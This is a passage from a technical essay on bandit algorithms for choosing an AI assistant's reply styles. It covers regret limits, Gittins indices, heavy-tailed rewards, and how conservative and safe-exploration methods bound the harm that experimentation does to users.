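|---|---|---|
| 0.59 | about 66,500 | 665 |
| 0.50 | 677 | 68 |
| 0.30 | 75 | 23 |

A style that is only slightly worse than the best one takes far longer to tell apart from it, but each use does less harm. The limit applies to each inferior style separately, so ten styles that succeed half the time would together need about 6,770 uses.

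These counts are approximate because the theorem describes what happens as T grows without bound. *KL-UCB-switch* (2018) shows that the next term in the best achievable count is negative and of order ln(ln T), so the true minimum at a million rounds may be noticeably lower than 677. Some rules reach the limit in the long run. Agrawal and Goyal prove this for Thompson sampling when rewards are 0 or 1, and *Regret Tail Characterization of Optimal Bandit Algorithms with Generic Rewards* (2026) gives an upper bound with the same leading term for a wider range of rewards. UCB1's guarantee of 11,060 uses is about 16 times the limit.

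### A simpler form of the Gittins index

Farias and Gutin (2022), in *Optimistic Gittins Indices*, modified the Gittins index to avoid its heavy computation and its tendency to settle on an arm too early. The exact index compares an arm with a guaranteed payment of λ per step, and computing it requires accounting for everything the learner might observe later. The simplest optimistic index assumes instead that the learner uses the arm once and then finds out its true success rate. The learner can then keep the arm forever or take the payment forever, whichever is worth more.

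Write R for the arm's unknown success rate. The index is the λ that satisfies

λ = E[R] + γ·E[max(λ − R, 0)].

The last term is the value of being able to switch to the payment if the arm turns out to be worse. For an untried arm with a uniform prior, the equation becomes λ = 0.5 + γλ²/2. At γ = 0.9 the solution is 0.760, compared with 0.703 for the exact index. The approximation is always at least as high as the exact value, since free information can't make an arm worth less. It gets closer when the free information comes later. The index is 0.721 if the information comes after three uses and 0.712 after five.

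For the three styles in the first table, the one-step indices at γ = 0.9 are 0.724 for A, 0.702 for B and 0.374 for C. The exact indices are 0.658, 0.635 and 0.302, so A ranks first under both. At γ = 0.99 the one-step index is 0.844 for B and 0.836 for A, so a more patient operator would try B. In an earlier 2016 version of the paper, Gutin and Farias pointed out that the one-step index can also serve as an upper confidence bound on the arm's success rate.

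Farias and Gutin set the discount factor to 1 − 1/t in round t to keep the learner from settling too early. As the factor rises, the learner gives more weight to future rewards and goes back to arms that it would otherwise have abandoned. They prove that the resulting rule reaches the Lai–Robbins limit when rewards are 0 or 1 and the learner starts with no preference. It is an open question whether the exact index also reaches the limit with the same schedule.

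Across 1,000 simulations with ten arms and 1,000 rounds each, average regret was 18.1 for the one-step index, 17.5 for the exact index and 27.4 for Thompson sampling. A run took 0.19 seconds with the one-step index and hours with the exact one. With 100 arms and a million rounds, the one-step index had 17% less regret than Thompson sampling. In both tests, the arms' success rates came from the same uniform distribution that was used as the starting belief, which favours any rule that relies on starting beliefs.

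### Linear UCB for different kinds of request

All the rules so far look for one arm that is best for everybody. An operator could run a separate bandit for each kind of request, but then what the learner finds out about one kind doesn't help with another. With 1,000 kinds of request and 1,000 conversations of each, the Lai–Robbins formula gives 338 uses of the worse style for each kind, or 338,000 in all. The formula is rough for such short series, but it shows how often separate learning can use the worse style.

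Linear UCB shares results between contexts. It describes each request by a list of numbers, x, and assumes that an arm's expected reward is a weighted sum of them. The weights are unknown and differ between arms. For each arm, the learner estimates the weights θ from past results and calculates

θ·x + α·√(xᵀM⁻¹x), where M = I + the sum of xxᵀ over the arm's past uses.

It then uses the arm with the highest score. The first term is the predicted reward. The second is a bonus that is large when x differs from the requests on which the learner has used the arm before. The operator sets α, which controls how much the learner explores. I is the identity matrix, which keeps the calculation stable when there are few results. The estimate of θ is M⁻¹ times the sum of rx, where r is the reward from each past use.

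Let x be (1, 0) for a request from an engineer and (1, 1) for one from a beginner. Suppose the learner has used a style with eight engineers and no beginners, and the style succeeded six times. The estimated weights are then 0.67 and 0, so the predicted success rate is 0.67 for both groups. This is below the observed 0.75 because the identity matrix pulls estimates towards zero. With α = 1, the bonus is 0.33 for an engineer and 1.05 for a beginner, because the estimate is much less certain for beginners.

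If the linear assumption is right and α is large enough, regret is at most of order d√T, ignoring logarithmic factors, where d is the number of unknown weights. This bound doesn't depend on the number of different contexts. But if a style helps beginners with code and confuses them on everything else, a linear model can't represent that with these two numbers, and the learner may stay wrong however much data it collects. The operator would have to add a number that identifies beginners' questions about code.

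### Duelling bandits for pairs of replies

In a duelling bandit, the learner chooses a pair of arms each time. Each pair has a probability that users prefer one arm to the other, which replaces the separate success rates of the arms. The learner usually looks for an arm that more than half of users prefer to each of the alternatives. If such an arm exists, the regret from a comparison is the average shortfall of the two arms shown, where an arm's shortfall is the probability that users prefer the best arm to it, minus 0.5. For example, if 60% of users prefer the best style to another, showing the two together gives a regret of (0.1 + 0)/2 = 0.05. Regret is zero only if both replies use the best style, and such a comparison provides no information about the other styles.

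The relative upper confidence bound rule adapts UCB to comparisons between pairs of arms. The learner gives each ordered pair a score, which is the share of their comparisons that the first arm has won plus a bonus of √(α ln t / m). Here m is the number of comparisons between the two arms, t is the number of comparisons overall, and α is a constant above 1/2. An arm is a candidate for the best if its score against every other arm is at least 1/2. The learner picks a candidate at random and compares it with the arm that has the highest score against it.

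Suppose A has beaten B in 6 of 10 comparisons and C in 18 of 20, while B has beaten C in 7 of 10. With α = 0.51, C's score against A is 0.10 + 0.31 = 0.41, so C is not a candidate. B's score against A is 0.40 + 0.43 = 0.83, so B is still a candidate. Whether the learner picks A or B, the other is the strongest challenger, so the next user sees A beside B, the comparison that is still undecided.

The rule's regret grows logarithmically if one arm beats all the others. But preferences can be circular, with most users preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. No arm then beats all the others, so the operator has to choose another target, such as the arm with the highest average share of wins.

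### What language-model systems use

In a survey, Chen and colleagues found bandit methods in many parts of language-model systems. They list epsilon-greedy, UCB-style scores and Thompson sampling among the standard ways to explore, along with methods that eliminate arms as evidence against them builds up. This doesn't show that any commercial assistant uses these rules on its users. The clearest case of commercial use is in advertising. According to Agrawal and Goyal, the system that predicted clicks on Bing's search advertisements used the idea of Thompson sampling.

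Farias and Gutin tested the optimistic index only in simulations and left its extension to contexts for later work, so its use in an assistant is only a possibility. Linear UCB would suit personalization, and duelling bandits would suit the comparison of replies. Language-model researchers are actively studying both tasks. Developers already train models on people's preferences between replies, but collecting those preferences is a duelling bandit only if earlier answers determine which pair of replies the next user sees.

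## What do these rules assume about harm?

The rules in the previous section give the worst possible reply a reward of 0 and the best a reward of 1. A reply that wastes a minute and a reply that leads someone to delete their only copy of a file can both count as 0. Both the regret guarantees and the argument that early mistakes are worth making depend on limiting rewards to this range.

### How UCB1 uses the limit

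UCB1 works because an arm's measured average is probably close to its true average. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012), in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*, derive this from Hoeffding's lemma. If X is a reward between 0 and 1 with average μ, then for every number λ,

E[e^(λ(X − μ))] ≤ e^(λ²/8).

The left side becomes very large if extreme rewards are at all likely, so the inequality limits how likely they can be. Markov's inequality turns this into a statement about averages. Under it, a quantity that is never negative reaches k times its average with probability at most 1/k. With the best choice of λ, the probability that an arm's true average exceeds its measured average by more than w after s uses is at most e^(−2sw²). Setting w equal to UCB1's bonus, √(2 ln n / s), makes this bound 1/n⁴, which the regret guarantee relies on.

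The formula can be badly wrong when rare harms are outside the assumed range. Suppose that in every 1,000 conversations a new style succeeds 900 times, fails harmlessly 99 times and once causes a harm that the operator values at −1,000. Its true average is −0.1. The chance that no harm appears in the first 500 uses is 61%, and the measured average would then be about 0.9, an error of about 1. According to the formula, the probability of an error of even 0.1 after 500 uses is below one in 20,000.

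An operator who knows the worst possible loss can correct the formula by multiplying the bonus by the width of the reward range. But a larger possible loss then makes the learner try uncertain arms more often, because the bonus depends only on how good an arm might be. If rewards run from −9 to 1, the range is 10 wide and the limit on uses of an inferior arm is 100 times as high. For two styles whose averages differ by 0.1, the limit rises from about 11,060 uses in a million conversations to 1.1 million, which is more than the total number of conversations.

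### Why early mistakes are affordable

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, a learner that uses the wrong arm N times in T conversations loses at most N/T per conversation on average. This average loss shrinks towards zero if N grows more slowly than T. UCB1 is guaranteed to lose at most 1,106 successes in a million conversations, or about one in every 900. But if rewards could fall below 0, a single loss of a million would cancel the rewards of a million perfect conversations.

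The Gittins theorem needs a limit on rewards for a similar reason. If no reward exceeds C in absolute value, the discounted total can't exceed C/(1 − γ) in absolute value, so every mistake loses only a finite amount of reward. When there is one arm and a reward for stopping, *The Gittins index is optimal for dynamic allocation with conditionally independent filtrations* (Wang, 2023) requires only that the expected discounted total of the arm's rewards be finite. For several arms, it assumes that all rewards are positive and below a common limit. Positive rewards can still represent harm, because adding the same constant to every reward changes no decision.

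Expected losses can be infinite even if each possible loss is finite. Suppose a reply causes its user a loss of 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected loss, so the total is infinite, and no finite benefit could justify trying the reply. Some guarantees are provably impossible when losses have no limit.

### Heavy-tailed rewards

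A distribution has heavy tails if extreme values are rare but common enough to distort an average. In *Bandits with heavy tail*, Bubeck, Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi (2012) replace the fixed limit on rewards with the condition that, for some a above 0 and no greater than 1, the average of |X|^(1+a) is at most a known number u, where X is a reward. Individual rewards can then be arbitrarily large, but their mean is finite. If a = 1, the condition amounts to a finite variance.

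Their rule keeps the structure of UCB but replaces the ordinary average with an estimate that is less sensitive to extreme results. One such estimate divides the results into blocks, averages each block and takes the median of those averages. If rewards have finite variance, regret is of the same order as with bounded rewards. When a is below 1, regret still grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds, T, but an inferior arm's share of it grows with 1/Δ^(1/a) instead of 1/Δ, where Δ is the arm's gap from the best. For a gap of 0.1, this factor is 10 when a = 1, 100 when a = 1/2 and 10,000 when a = 1/4. Bubeck and colleagues prove that no consistent policy can avoid this growth on every such problem. In the worst case, regret grows roughly as T^(1/(1+a)), which approaches T as a approaches 0. *Optimal Algorithms for Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits with Heavy Tailed Rewards* (2020)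 shows that the rule's own worst-case regret also includes a logarithmic factor that better analysis can't remove.

The proof uses two arms that usually pay nothing and occasionally pay a large amount. Replacing the large payments with large losses shows what this kind of learning costs users. Suppose two reply styles are equally useful, but one causes a severe harm twice as often as the other. The Lai–Robbins formula then gives these approximate figures for a million conversations:

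| Size of each loss | Harm rate of the worse style | Harm rate of the better style | Necessary uses of the worse style | Severe harms in those uses | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4% | 2% | 1,740 | 70 | 174 |
| 25 | 0.8% | 0.4% | 8,890 | 71 | 889 |
| 250 | 0.08% | 0.04% | 89,400 | 71 | 8,940 |

The styles' averages differ by 0.1 in every row. The learner needs about 70 examples of severe harm from the worse style, however bad each one is, so total damage rises with severity.

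A robust estimate doesn't reduce that damage. The simplest one that Bubeck and colleagues analyse counts a result as zero if its size exceeds a limit, which rises with the number of uses. For the style that causes a loss of 25 in 0.8% of conversations, the true value of u is 5. If the operator sets u to that value and the loss occurs on the style's hundredth use, in round 200, the limit is about 7 and the learner records a zero. This makes statistical sense, since one extreme result is weak evidence about an average and the bonus allows for the omission, but the user has still been harmed.

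### The worked example with a harmful failure

In the earlier example, an established style earns 0.6 per conversation, and a new style has a 0.3 probability of always succeeding and otherwise always fails. Suppose each failure now has a reward of −H instead of 0. The total weight on all the conversations, including the first, is W = 1/(1 − γ).

If the new style is good, every conversation gains 0.4, which is worth 0.4W in total. If it is bad, the first user gets −H instead of 0.6, and the operator then returns to the old style. The trial is worthwhile if 0.3 × 0.4W is greater than 0.7 × (H + 0.6), which means

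H < (0.3/0.7) × 0.4W − 0.6.

The index of the new style is (0.3W − 0.7H)/(0.7 + 0.3W), and comparing it with 0.6 gives the same limits:

| γ | Total weight W | Largest H at which the operator tries the new style |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 1.1 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 16.5 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 171 |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 | 1,714 |

The new style is as risky at the bottom of the table as at the top. The operator accepts more harm to the present user only because later users count for more. The index therefore weighs harm against later benefit but sets no limit on it, since for any finite H, a discount factor close enough to 1 will justify the trial. If W is a million, the index policy will try a style that has a 1% chance of being perfect and a 99% chance of harming the first user by 4,000.

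*The Learning Component of Dynamic Allocation Indices* (Gittins and Wang, 1992) defines the learning component of an index as the index minus the expected immediate reward. With γ = 0.99 and H = 16, the first user's expected reward is −10.9 but the index is 0.61, so the learning component is 11.5. Upper confidence bounds have a similar effect. For normally distributed rewards, *A Note on the Equivalence of Upper Confidence Bounds* (2019) shows that the Gittins index is close to an upper confidence bound when γ is near 1, so a UCB learner in such a problem behaves much like a very patient operator.

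The calculation also leaves out how the harm is distributed. *Gittins' theorem under uncertainty* (2019) notes that the earlier proofs of the theorem all assume the goal is to optimize the expected discounted total, with no aversion to risk. Suppose 999 failures in 1,000 are harmless and the other does the user 1,000 units of harm. The expected harm per failure is 1 unit, so an operator with γ = 0.9 tries the new style, just as if every failure did 1 unit of harm.

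### What a regret total leaves out

Regret adds up losses without showing who bears them. A regret of 68 could mean that 68 people each lost one success, or that a few beginners lost all 68 because the new style used words they didn't know. Regret also doesn't show whether a loss was reversible. If a bad suggestion breaks a program, one user may undo the change in seconds while another has already overwritten the only working copy, but both cases get a reward of 0.

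A bandit problem can leave out harm to third parties altogether. If an assistant helps someone write a convincing false accusation, the user may accept the reply, and the system then records a success without counting any harm to the person accused.

Regret compares each choice with the best arm, so it also leaves out harm that every arm causes. If the system gives dangerous medical advice in one conversation in 1,000 whichever reply style it uses, that advice adds nothing to regret.

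Expected regret also averages over good and bad runs of the same learner. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi report that UCB's regret is usually close to its expected value, which grows only logarithmically. But the probability of a loss proportional to the number of rounds shrinks only polynomially as the number of rounds grows. Such a loss can occur if the best arm gives several bad results early on, because the learner then tries it so rarely that correcting the mistake takes a very long time.

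Fan and Glynn (2021), in *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms*, prove that policies tuned to reach the Lai–Robbins limit necessarily have a very heavy-tailed regret distribution. They also show that regret can grow much faster than the usual theory suggests if the learner's assumptions about rewards are even slightly wrong. UCB can be made more robust, but making very bad runs rarer requires more exploration, and therefore more trials on users in ordinary runs.

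### Exploration that never stops

A bandit learner always gets another turn with the same arms. But *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) studies agents whose actions can permanently change what is possible later. Rewards are still between 0 and 1. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in any environment that a computer could simulate, its expected future reward eventually approaches the best available from its current position.

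They prove that, with probability 1, any given event will either happen or become inaccessible to such an agent. An event is inaccessible if, after some point, the agent never has a recognizable opportunity to cause it with more than a negligible probability. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent will either be destroyed or become what they call incapacitated. The theorem assumes that no course of action earns nearly the maximum reward forever.

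The proof works because past experience can never rule out a reward for trying something once more. Suppose the agent has tried an action 1,000 times and then stops for good. In some possible environment that matches everything it has seen, the next attempt would bring the maximum reward forever. An agent that is optimal in every environment can't ignore this possibility, so it has to keep trying everything. If each attempt has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving 500 attempts is below 0.7%.

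The definition of optimality doesn't penalize this outcome. Once an agent is in a trap where every future reward is zero, no action can earn more, so whatever the agent does from then on counts as optimal.

The theorem applies to agents that can't exclude any computable environment in advance, and it doesn't specify how soon the event happens. An assistant that chooses among ten approved reply styles never tries everything, but a consistent bandit policy keeps using its inferior arms, as with the 677 uses of the 50% style in the Lai–Robbins example. If each of those uses also has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing an irreversible harm that the reward doesn't record, the chance of at least one such harm is 49% in a million conversations, and it approaches 100% as the conversations continue.

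Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which explores by letting a mentor choose the action, and does so more often when it expects to learn more. In the limit, Mentee performs at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it hands over control falls to zero. In a simple simulated environment with irreversible outcomes, it did better than its weak mentor and the asymptotically optimal agents. Deferring to the mentor protects against a harm only if the mentor, who might be a person or an existing system, avoids that harm.

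### Harm as a negative reward

One could object that the theory can already handle harm by recording it as a large negative reward. The Gittins theorem permits this if the losses are bounded, and Scully and Terenin explicitly allow negative rewards in their account of Pandora's box. In the worked example, setting H to 100 reduces the new style's index to −1.3 at γ = 0.99, so the operator never tries it. Counting harm this way also lets the operator accept a tiny risk for a large benefit, which the operator of almost any useful product has to do.

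An example from Cohen and colleagues supports this objection. An agent with γ = 0.9 repeatedly chooses between a sure reward of 1/2 and an uncertain action. The uncertain action gives a reward of 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, but there is a 50% chance that it will always give 0. On a scale where a reward of 1 at every step is worth 1, trying the action at the start raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets 0, the probability that it will always give 0 rises to 102/103. Another attempt would then be worth at most 0.455, so the agent stops exploring. Cohen and colleagues consider this reasonable, given what happens to agents that never stop.

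But the simpler rules respond poorly to a penalty. UCB1 tries every style once before it compares scores, so somebody receives each new style no matter how large H is. Epsilon-greedy with three styles and ε = 0.1 still uses the worst one in 3.3% of conversations, even after hundreds of failures scored at −100 each. A penalty can prevent the first trial only if the learner starts with a prior over how likely the harm is and uses it to plan.

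The operator must also know the right value of H in advance. Setting H to 100 blocks the trial at γ = 0.99 but permits it at γ = 0.999. The system must then detect the harm, which delayed or missing feedback can prevent. Making H infinite doesn't solve the problem, because the established style probably also has some small chance of causing the same harm. Both styles would then have an expected value of minus infinity, and the calculation couldn't choose between them.

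Even when H puts the correct weight on harm, the index policy can expose one person to harm for the benefit of others. At γ = 0.99 and H = 16, the first user's expected reward is 0.6 from the old style and −10.9 from the new one. The policy still uses the new style because later users will each gain 0.4 if it turns out to be good. Almost none of that benefit reaches the first user unless they come back often. Raising H only increases the number of later users needed to justify the trial.

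## Can exploration be kept close to the performance of an existing system?

Most operators who want to try something new already have a system that works acceptably. A conservative bandit treats that system as a baseline policy and limits how far the learner's total reward may fall below what the baseline would have earned. *Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) introduced the problem with a fictional company that can't afford to lose more than 10% of its revenue at any point while it experiments with its website.

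Write μ₀ for the baseline's average reward and α for the share of it that the operator is prepared to lose. After every round t, the arms used so far must satisfy

μ(a₁) + μ(a₂) + … + μ(a_t) ≥ (1 − α)·μ₀·t.

Because this has to hold after every round, the learner can't lose heavily at first and make up for it later. The limit applies to the average rewards of the arms, because luck alone would often break a limit on actual successes. For example, if the baseline succeeds 60% of the time and α is 0.05, the minimum after 100 conversations is 57 successes, and the baseline itself would fall below that about 24% of the time.

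### A budget earned by the baseline

Wu and colleagues call the left side minus the right side the budget. Each baseline round adds αμ₀ to the budget, and each round with an arm that never succeeds subtracts (1 − α)μ₀.

With μ₀ = 0.6 and α = 0.05, the required minimum total rises by 0.57 each round. A baseline round earns 0.6 in expectation, so 1,000 of them build a margin of 30. Each round with zero reward reduces that margin by 0.57, so the learner can take 52 of them (30/0.57 ≈ 52.6). After those 1,052 rounds, its expected total is 600 and the minimum is 599.64. One more zero-reward round would raise the minimum to 600.21, above the expected total.

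A new style that succeeds half the time uses 0.07 per round, so the same budget lasts 428 rounds. A style that succeeds at least 57% of the time uses none of it.

### The check before each trial

The learner doesn't know the new styles' success rates, so it can't calculate the budget exactly. Wu and colleagues' algorithm, Conservative UCB, uses a pessimistic estimate instead. If the baseline's average reward is known, each round has four steps:

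1. Calculate a confidence interval for each new style. With K new styles, a style that the learner has used s times gets its measured average plus or minus √(2 ln(Ks³/δ)/s), where δ is the accepted probability of error. The lower end can't go below zero.
2. Find the arm with the highest upper end, as UCB does.
3. Calculate what the budget would be after using that arm, if every new style used so far, and the proposed one, were only as good as the lower end of its interval.
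4. Use the proposed arm if this budget is at least zero. Otherwise, use the baseline.

All the intervals are correct at once with probability at least 1 − δ, so the limit holds throughout with at least that probability.

Suppose the only new style succeeds 70% of the time and δ is 0.01. The check initially counts each trial as worth nothing, so the learner needs 19 baseline conversations before the first trial. It then tries the new style once every 20 conversations until it has done so about 71 times, when the lower end of the interval rises above zero. Trials then become more frequent. If the measured success rate stays at 70%, the check stops blocking the new style after about 930 uses of it and 3,200 uses of the baseline.

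The new style was better all along, so the system could have used it in those 3,200 baseline conversations and stayed within the limit, with about 320 more successes.

### What the limit adds to regret

Over n rounds, the regret of Conservative UCB is at most of order

√(nKL) + KL/(αμ₀),

where L grows about as fast as the logarithm of n. The first term is what ordinary UCB can lose, and the second is the price of the limit. In the example, 1/(αμ₀) is 33, and halving α would double it.

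A simpler method, BudgetFirst, uses the baseline until the budget could cover the worst regret UCB is likely to have, then runs UCB without checks. This multiplies the first term by about 1/(αμ₀), which is much worse over many rounds. Wu and colleagues also prove that added regret of order K/(αμ₀) is unavoidable in the worst case, even if the limit has to hold only in the final round.

In simulations, the baseline had an average reward of 0.5, one other arm averaged 0.6 and three averaged 0.4. With α = 0.1, Conservative UCB eventually had nearly as little regret as UCB. An earlier method, Unbalanced MOSS, had low regret but broke the limit in early rounds because it guarantees the total reward only at the end.

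Wu and colleagues also give a version for rewards that can change in any way between 0 and 1. It allows a trial only if the rewards received so far would meet the minimum even if the trial earned nothing. The minimum is then always met, but the added regret grows with 1/(αμ₀)², which is about 1,100 in the example. Whether a better method could avoid this is an open question.

This version needs a baseline that gives the same reward every time. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) makes the same assumption and recommends its approach for health care and investment, where losses greater than the baseline's may be unacceptable. An established reply style, however, succeeds with some users and fails with others, so its reward isn't a constant 0.6.

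### Different kinds of request

In *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits*, Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2016) extended the idea to problems where the best choice depends on the context. Their algorithm, CLUCB, adds a check to linear UCB. It tracks which values of the linear formula's weights are plausible given the results so far, and goes ahead with a trial only if the limit would hold under the worst of those values. Otherwise it gives the baseline policy's reply to that request.

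Kazerouni and colleagues prove that CLUCB falls back on the baseline only a finite number of times, so the added regret eventually stops growing. But their bound on the number of fallbacks grows with the square of the number of weights and, in the worst case, with 1/α². They ran 1,000 simulations with 100 arms, each described by four numbers. CLUCB never broke the limit, but ordinary linear UCB did in a significant share of the first 1,000 rounds, especially when α was small.

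The limit applies to all users together, so gains in one group can offset losses in another. Suppose 900 engineers and 100 beginners use an assistant, and the old style succeeds with 60% of each group. A new style succeeds with 65% of engineers and 20% of beginners. The expected number of successes rises from 600 to 605, so the new style easily stays within the limit, although successes among beginners fall from 60 to 20. If the context doesn't show who is a beginner, the learner will even choose the new style over the old one.

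### Less cautious checks

Conservative UCB and CLUCB often use the baseline much more than they need to. *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2020) showed this by simulating a learner that could check the limit exactly. Its regret was almost the same as ordinary UCB's, so most of the regret that the conservative algorithms add came from uncertainty about whether a trial would stay within the limit, and very little from the limit itself.

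Their algorithm, CLUCB2, makes two changes. First, it subtracts a single margin for luck from the total reward that the trials earned, whereas Conservative UCB subtracts a separate margin for each style. Suppose a learner has used ten new styles 100 times each, and each has succeeded 60 times. With δ = 0.01, the margin for each style is 0.64, which is more than its success rate of 0.6, so Conservative UCB puts every lower end at zero and counts none of the 600 successes. Under the same assumption about noise, the single margin is about 211 successes, so CLUCB2 counts 389 of them.

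The second change applies when the most promising arm fails the check. The earlier algorithms then play the baseline, which gives them little information. CLUCB2 instead plays the arm with the highest upper confidence bound among those that pass, unless the baseline's reward is higher than that bound.

Garcelon and colleagues simulated 70 problems with ten arms each, for a million rounds with α = 0.05. Even on the problem where CLUCB2 had the smallest advantage, it had 51% less regret than Conservative UCB. The new margin alone reduced regret by 43%, and the new way of choosing arms reduced it by 12%.

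They also used real people's ratings of jokes to simulate a system learning the taste of a new user. The learner chose among 40 jokes in each of 100,000 rounds, with the tenth-best joke as the baseline and α = 0.01. Averaged over 100 users, CLUCB2 had less than half the regret of CLUCB.

Garcelon and colleagues also propose checking the minimum only at fixed intervals, since a manager might review results every few days. Between checkpoints, the learner may fall below the minimum as long as switching to the baseline would restore the total by the next one. This reduces regret but protects users less. With a checkpoint every 10,000 conversations and α = 0.05, the first 500 users could all get useless replies if the next 9,500 got the baseline.

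*Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that when choices affect later situations, returning to the baseline may not rebuild the budget immediately, because earlier choices may have left the learner in a bad position. For example, if an experimental reply confuses a user in the third turn of a conversation, the old style may do worse than usual in the fourth.

### Neural networks and limits on cost

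People's reactions to replies may not fit a linear formula well. Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee (2025), in *Conservative Contextual Bandits*, therefore allow any prediction model, including a neural network, if it can represent the true averages and its total prediction error grows slowly enough. They measure losses instead of rewards, such as 1 for a failure and 0 for a success, and require the learner's total expected loss to stay below 1 + α times the baseline's.

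Their first algorithm, C-SquareCB, predicts the cost of each arm and is less likely to choose arms with higher predicted costs. With K arms, an arm whose predicted cost is g above the lowest gets probability 1/(K + γg), and the arm with the lowest prediction gets the rest. Here γ controls exploration and is not a discount factor. For predicted costs of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.8 and γ = 50, the probabilities are 83%, 12.5% and 4%. The algorithm draws an arm, adds its predicted cost and a safety margin to the running total, and uses the baseline instead if the result is above the limit.

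With a neural network, regret over T rounds is at most of order √(KT log T) + K log T/α. Deb and colleagues report that their algorithms clearly outperformed earlier ones on real-world data while staying within the limit. But the proof uses a very cautious margin. If the baseline fails 40% of the time, α is 0.05 and δ is 0.01, the margin after a single trial is at least 42. The learner would need more than 2,100 baseline conversations to offset it, even though one trial can add at most one failure.

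Stating the limit in costs (here, failures) rather than rewards (successes) makes a large difference when the baseline is very reliable. Suppose the baseline succeeds 99% of the time and α is 0.05. The reward limit lets the success rate fall to 94.05%, which makes failures almost six times as common. The cost limit lets the failure rate rise only from 1% to 1.05%. After 1,000 baseline conversations, the reward limit allows another 52 conversations that are certain to fail, while the cost limit allows none.

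### Replacing the whole policy

The methods above decide before each choice whether to take a risk. *Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits* (Jagerman, Markov and de Rijke, 2020) introduces the Safe Exploration Algorithm (SEA), which instead keeps one policy in use until there is good evidence that another is better. SEA is designed for tasks such as search, where the context is a query, the arm is a ranked list of documents and the reward comes from clicks.

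SEA starts with the existing ranking system and records, for each query, the list shown, the reward, and the probability p that the system would choose that list. It uses these records to train a new policy that no user sees yet. To estimate how well the new policy would do, SEA multiplies each recorded reward by the new policy's probability of choosing the same list, divides by p, and averages the results. Dividing by p gives more weight to lists that the existing system rarely shows.

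SEA then calculates confidence intervals for both policies. It deploys the new policy only when the lower end of its interval reaches the upper end of the current policy's interval. The new policy can show lists that the old one never did, which provides evidence for the next replacement.

The same method could be used for reply styles. Suppose an assistant uses an old style with a 60% success rate for 90% of users and a new one with a 70% success rate for the rest. If the measured rates match the true ones and δ = 0.05, everyone would get the new style after about 12,000 conversations under SEA's formula. If only 1% of users got the new style at first, the switch would take about 90,000 conversations. The estimate is much less certain when few users get the new style, because a few results then have a large effect on it.

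Jagerman and colleagues prove that, at any given time, SEA avoids switching to a worse policy with probability at least 1 − 2δ, which is 90% for the δ of 0.05 in their experiments. The guarantee covers one point in time, but SEA checks after every query, so the chance of at least one bad switch over a long period could exceed 10%. They report that, in experiments on text classification and document retrieval, SEA earned more reward during training than both methods that learn only from old records and methods that explore from the start.

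In SEA's estimate, a list that the system has never shown contributes zero reward. This is cautious when zero is the worst possible reward, as it is for clicks. Zero would be too optimistic if an untried reply could delete a user's files.

### A limit on every round

A cumulative limit allows very bad service to one user if enough others are served well. If rewards can be negative, the budget of 30 from the earlier example is enough for one reply with an expected reward of −29. A million baseline conversations would build up a budget of 30,000, so the harm the limit allows to one person grows with the number of users.

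*Safe Linear Stochastic Bandits* (Khezeli and Bitar, 2020) applies the limit to each round separately. The expected reward of every arm the learner uses must be at least b, with high probability, and extra reward from earlier rounds cannot make up for a shortfall. If b is (1 − α) times the baseline's reward and the error probabilities sum to at most δ, the cumulative limit also holds.

If the arms were unrelated, this rule would prevent all exploration, because results from the old style couldn't be used to predict how the first use of a new one would turn out. Khezeli and Bitar therefore assume that each arm is a list of numbers, such as the doses of several drugs, and that expected reward is a weighted sum of them. The learner can then make a small change to a known safe arm and use the results to predict the effect of a larger change. It also needs to know a lower bound b₀ on the baseline's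 expected reward, and b has to be lower than b₀ to allow any change.

Their algorithm, SEGE, explores with the arm

(1 − ρ) × safe arm + ρ × random arm,

where ρ is small enough that even the worst random arm can't bring the expected reward below b. This is a real mixture, such as a slightly different combination of doses. Giving the random arm to a share ρ of users would not satisfy the limit, because those users would get an option with no guarantee. As evidence builds up, SEGE finds more arms whose lower confidence bounds are above b. It uses the arm that looks best if that arm is among them and the learner has explored enough.

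*Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (Moradipari, Thrampoulidis and Alizadeh, 2020) gives a formula for how far a trial can move from the baseline towards a random arm. If the baseline's reward is always r, the worst random arm could have a reward of −S, and a trial may lose at most a fraction α of the baseline's reward, the mixture is safe as long as the random arm's weight, ρ, is below αr/(S + r). With r = 0.6, α = 0.05 and S = 1, the limit is 0.019, so the first trials can move less than 2% of the way towards the random arm. If the worst reward could be −100, the limit would be 0.0003. Smaller changes are safer but provide less information, because detecting an effect 1.9% as large takes about 2,800 times as many observations.

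In Khezeli and Bitar's simulations, CLUCB broke the per-round limit early on, while SEGE stayed within it in all 250 runs. SEGE's regret grew faster than CLUCB's at first, then slowed as SEGE needed less exploration. Moradipari and colleagues' algorithm, SCLTS, replaces SEGE's choice of the best-looking arm with a form of Thompson sampling. They prove that SCLTS falls back on mixtures with the baseline at most on the order of log T times, compared with √T for SEGE. Going from one million rounds to ten million would raise log T by about 17% and more than triple √T. But the bound for SCLTS also grows with 1/α⁴, so halving α could multiply it by 16.

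These methods suit drug doses better than most choices an assistant makes. An operator can make replies slightly longer or more technical, but there may be no usable option 2% of the way from one model version to another. The linear assumption can also fail, because a warning with half the detail may be useless if it leaves out the part that matters.

A per-round limit applies to expected reward, so it can still let an experiment harm a single patient, contrary to what Moradipari and colleagues argue. Suppose a new reply style succeeds 70% of the time and deletes the user's files 1% of the time. If a success has a reward of 1 and every failure, including a deletion, has a reward of 0, the style's expected reward is 0.7, and it passes both kinds of limit against a baseline of 0.6.

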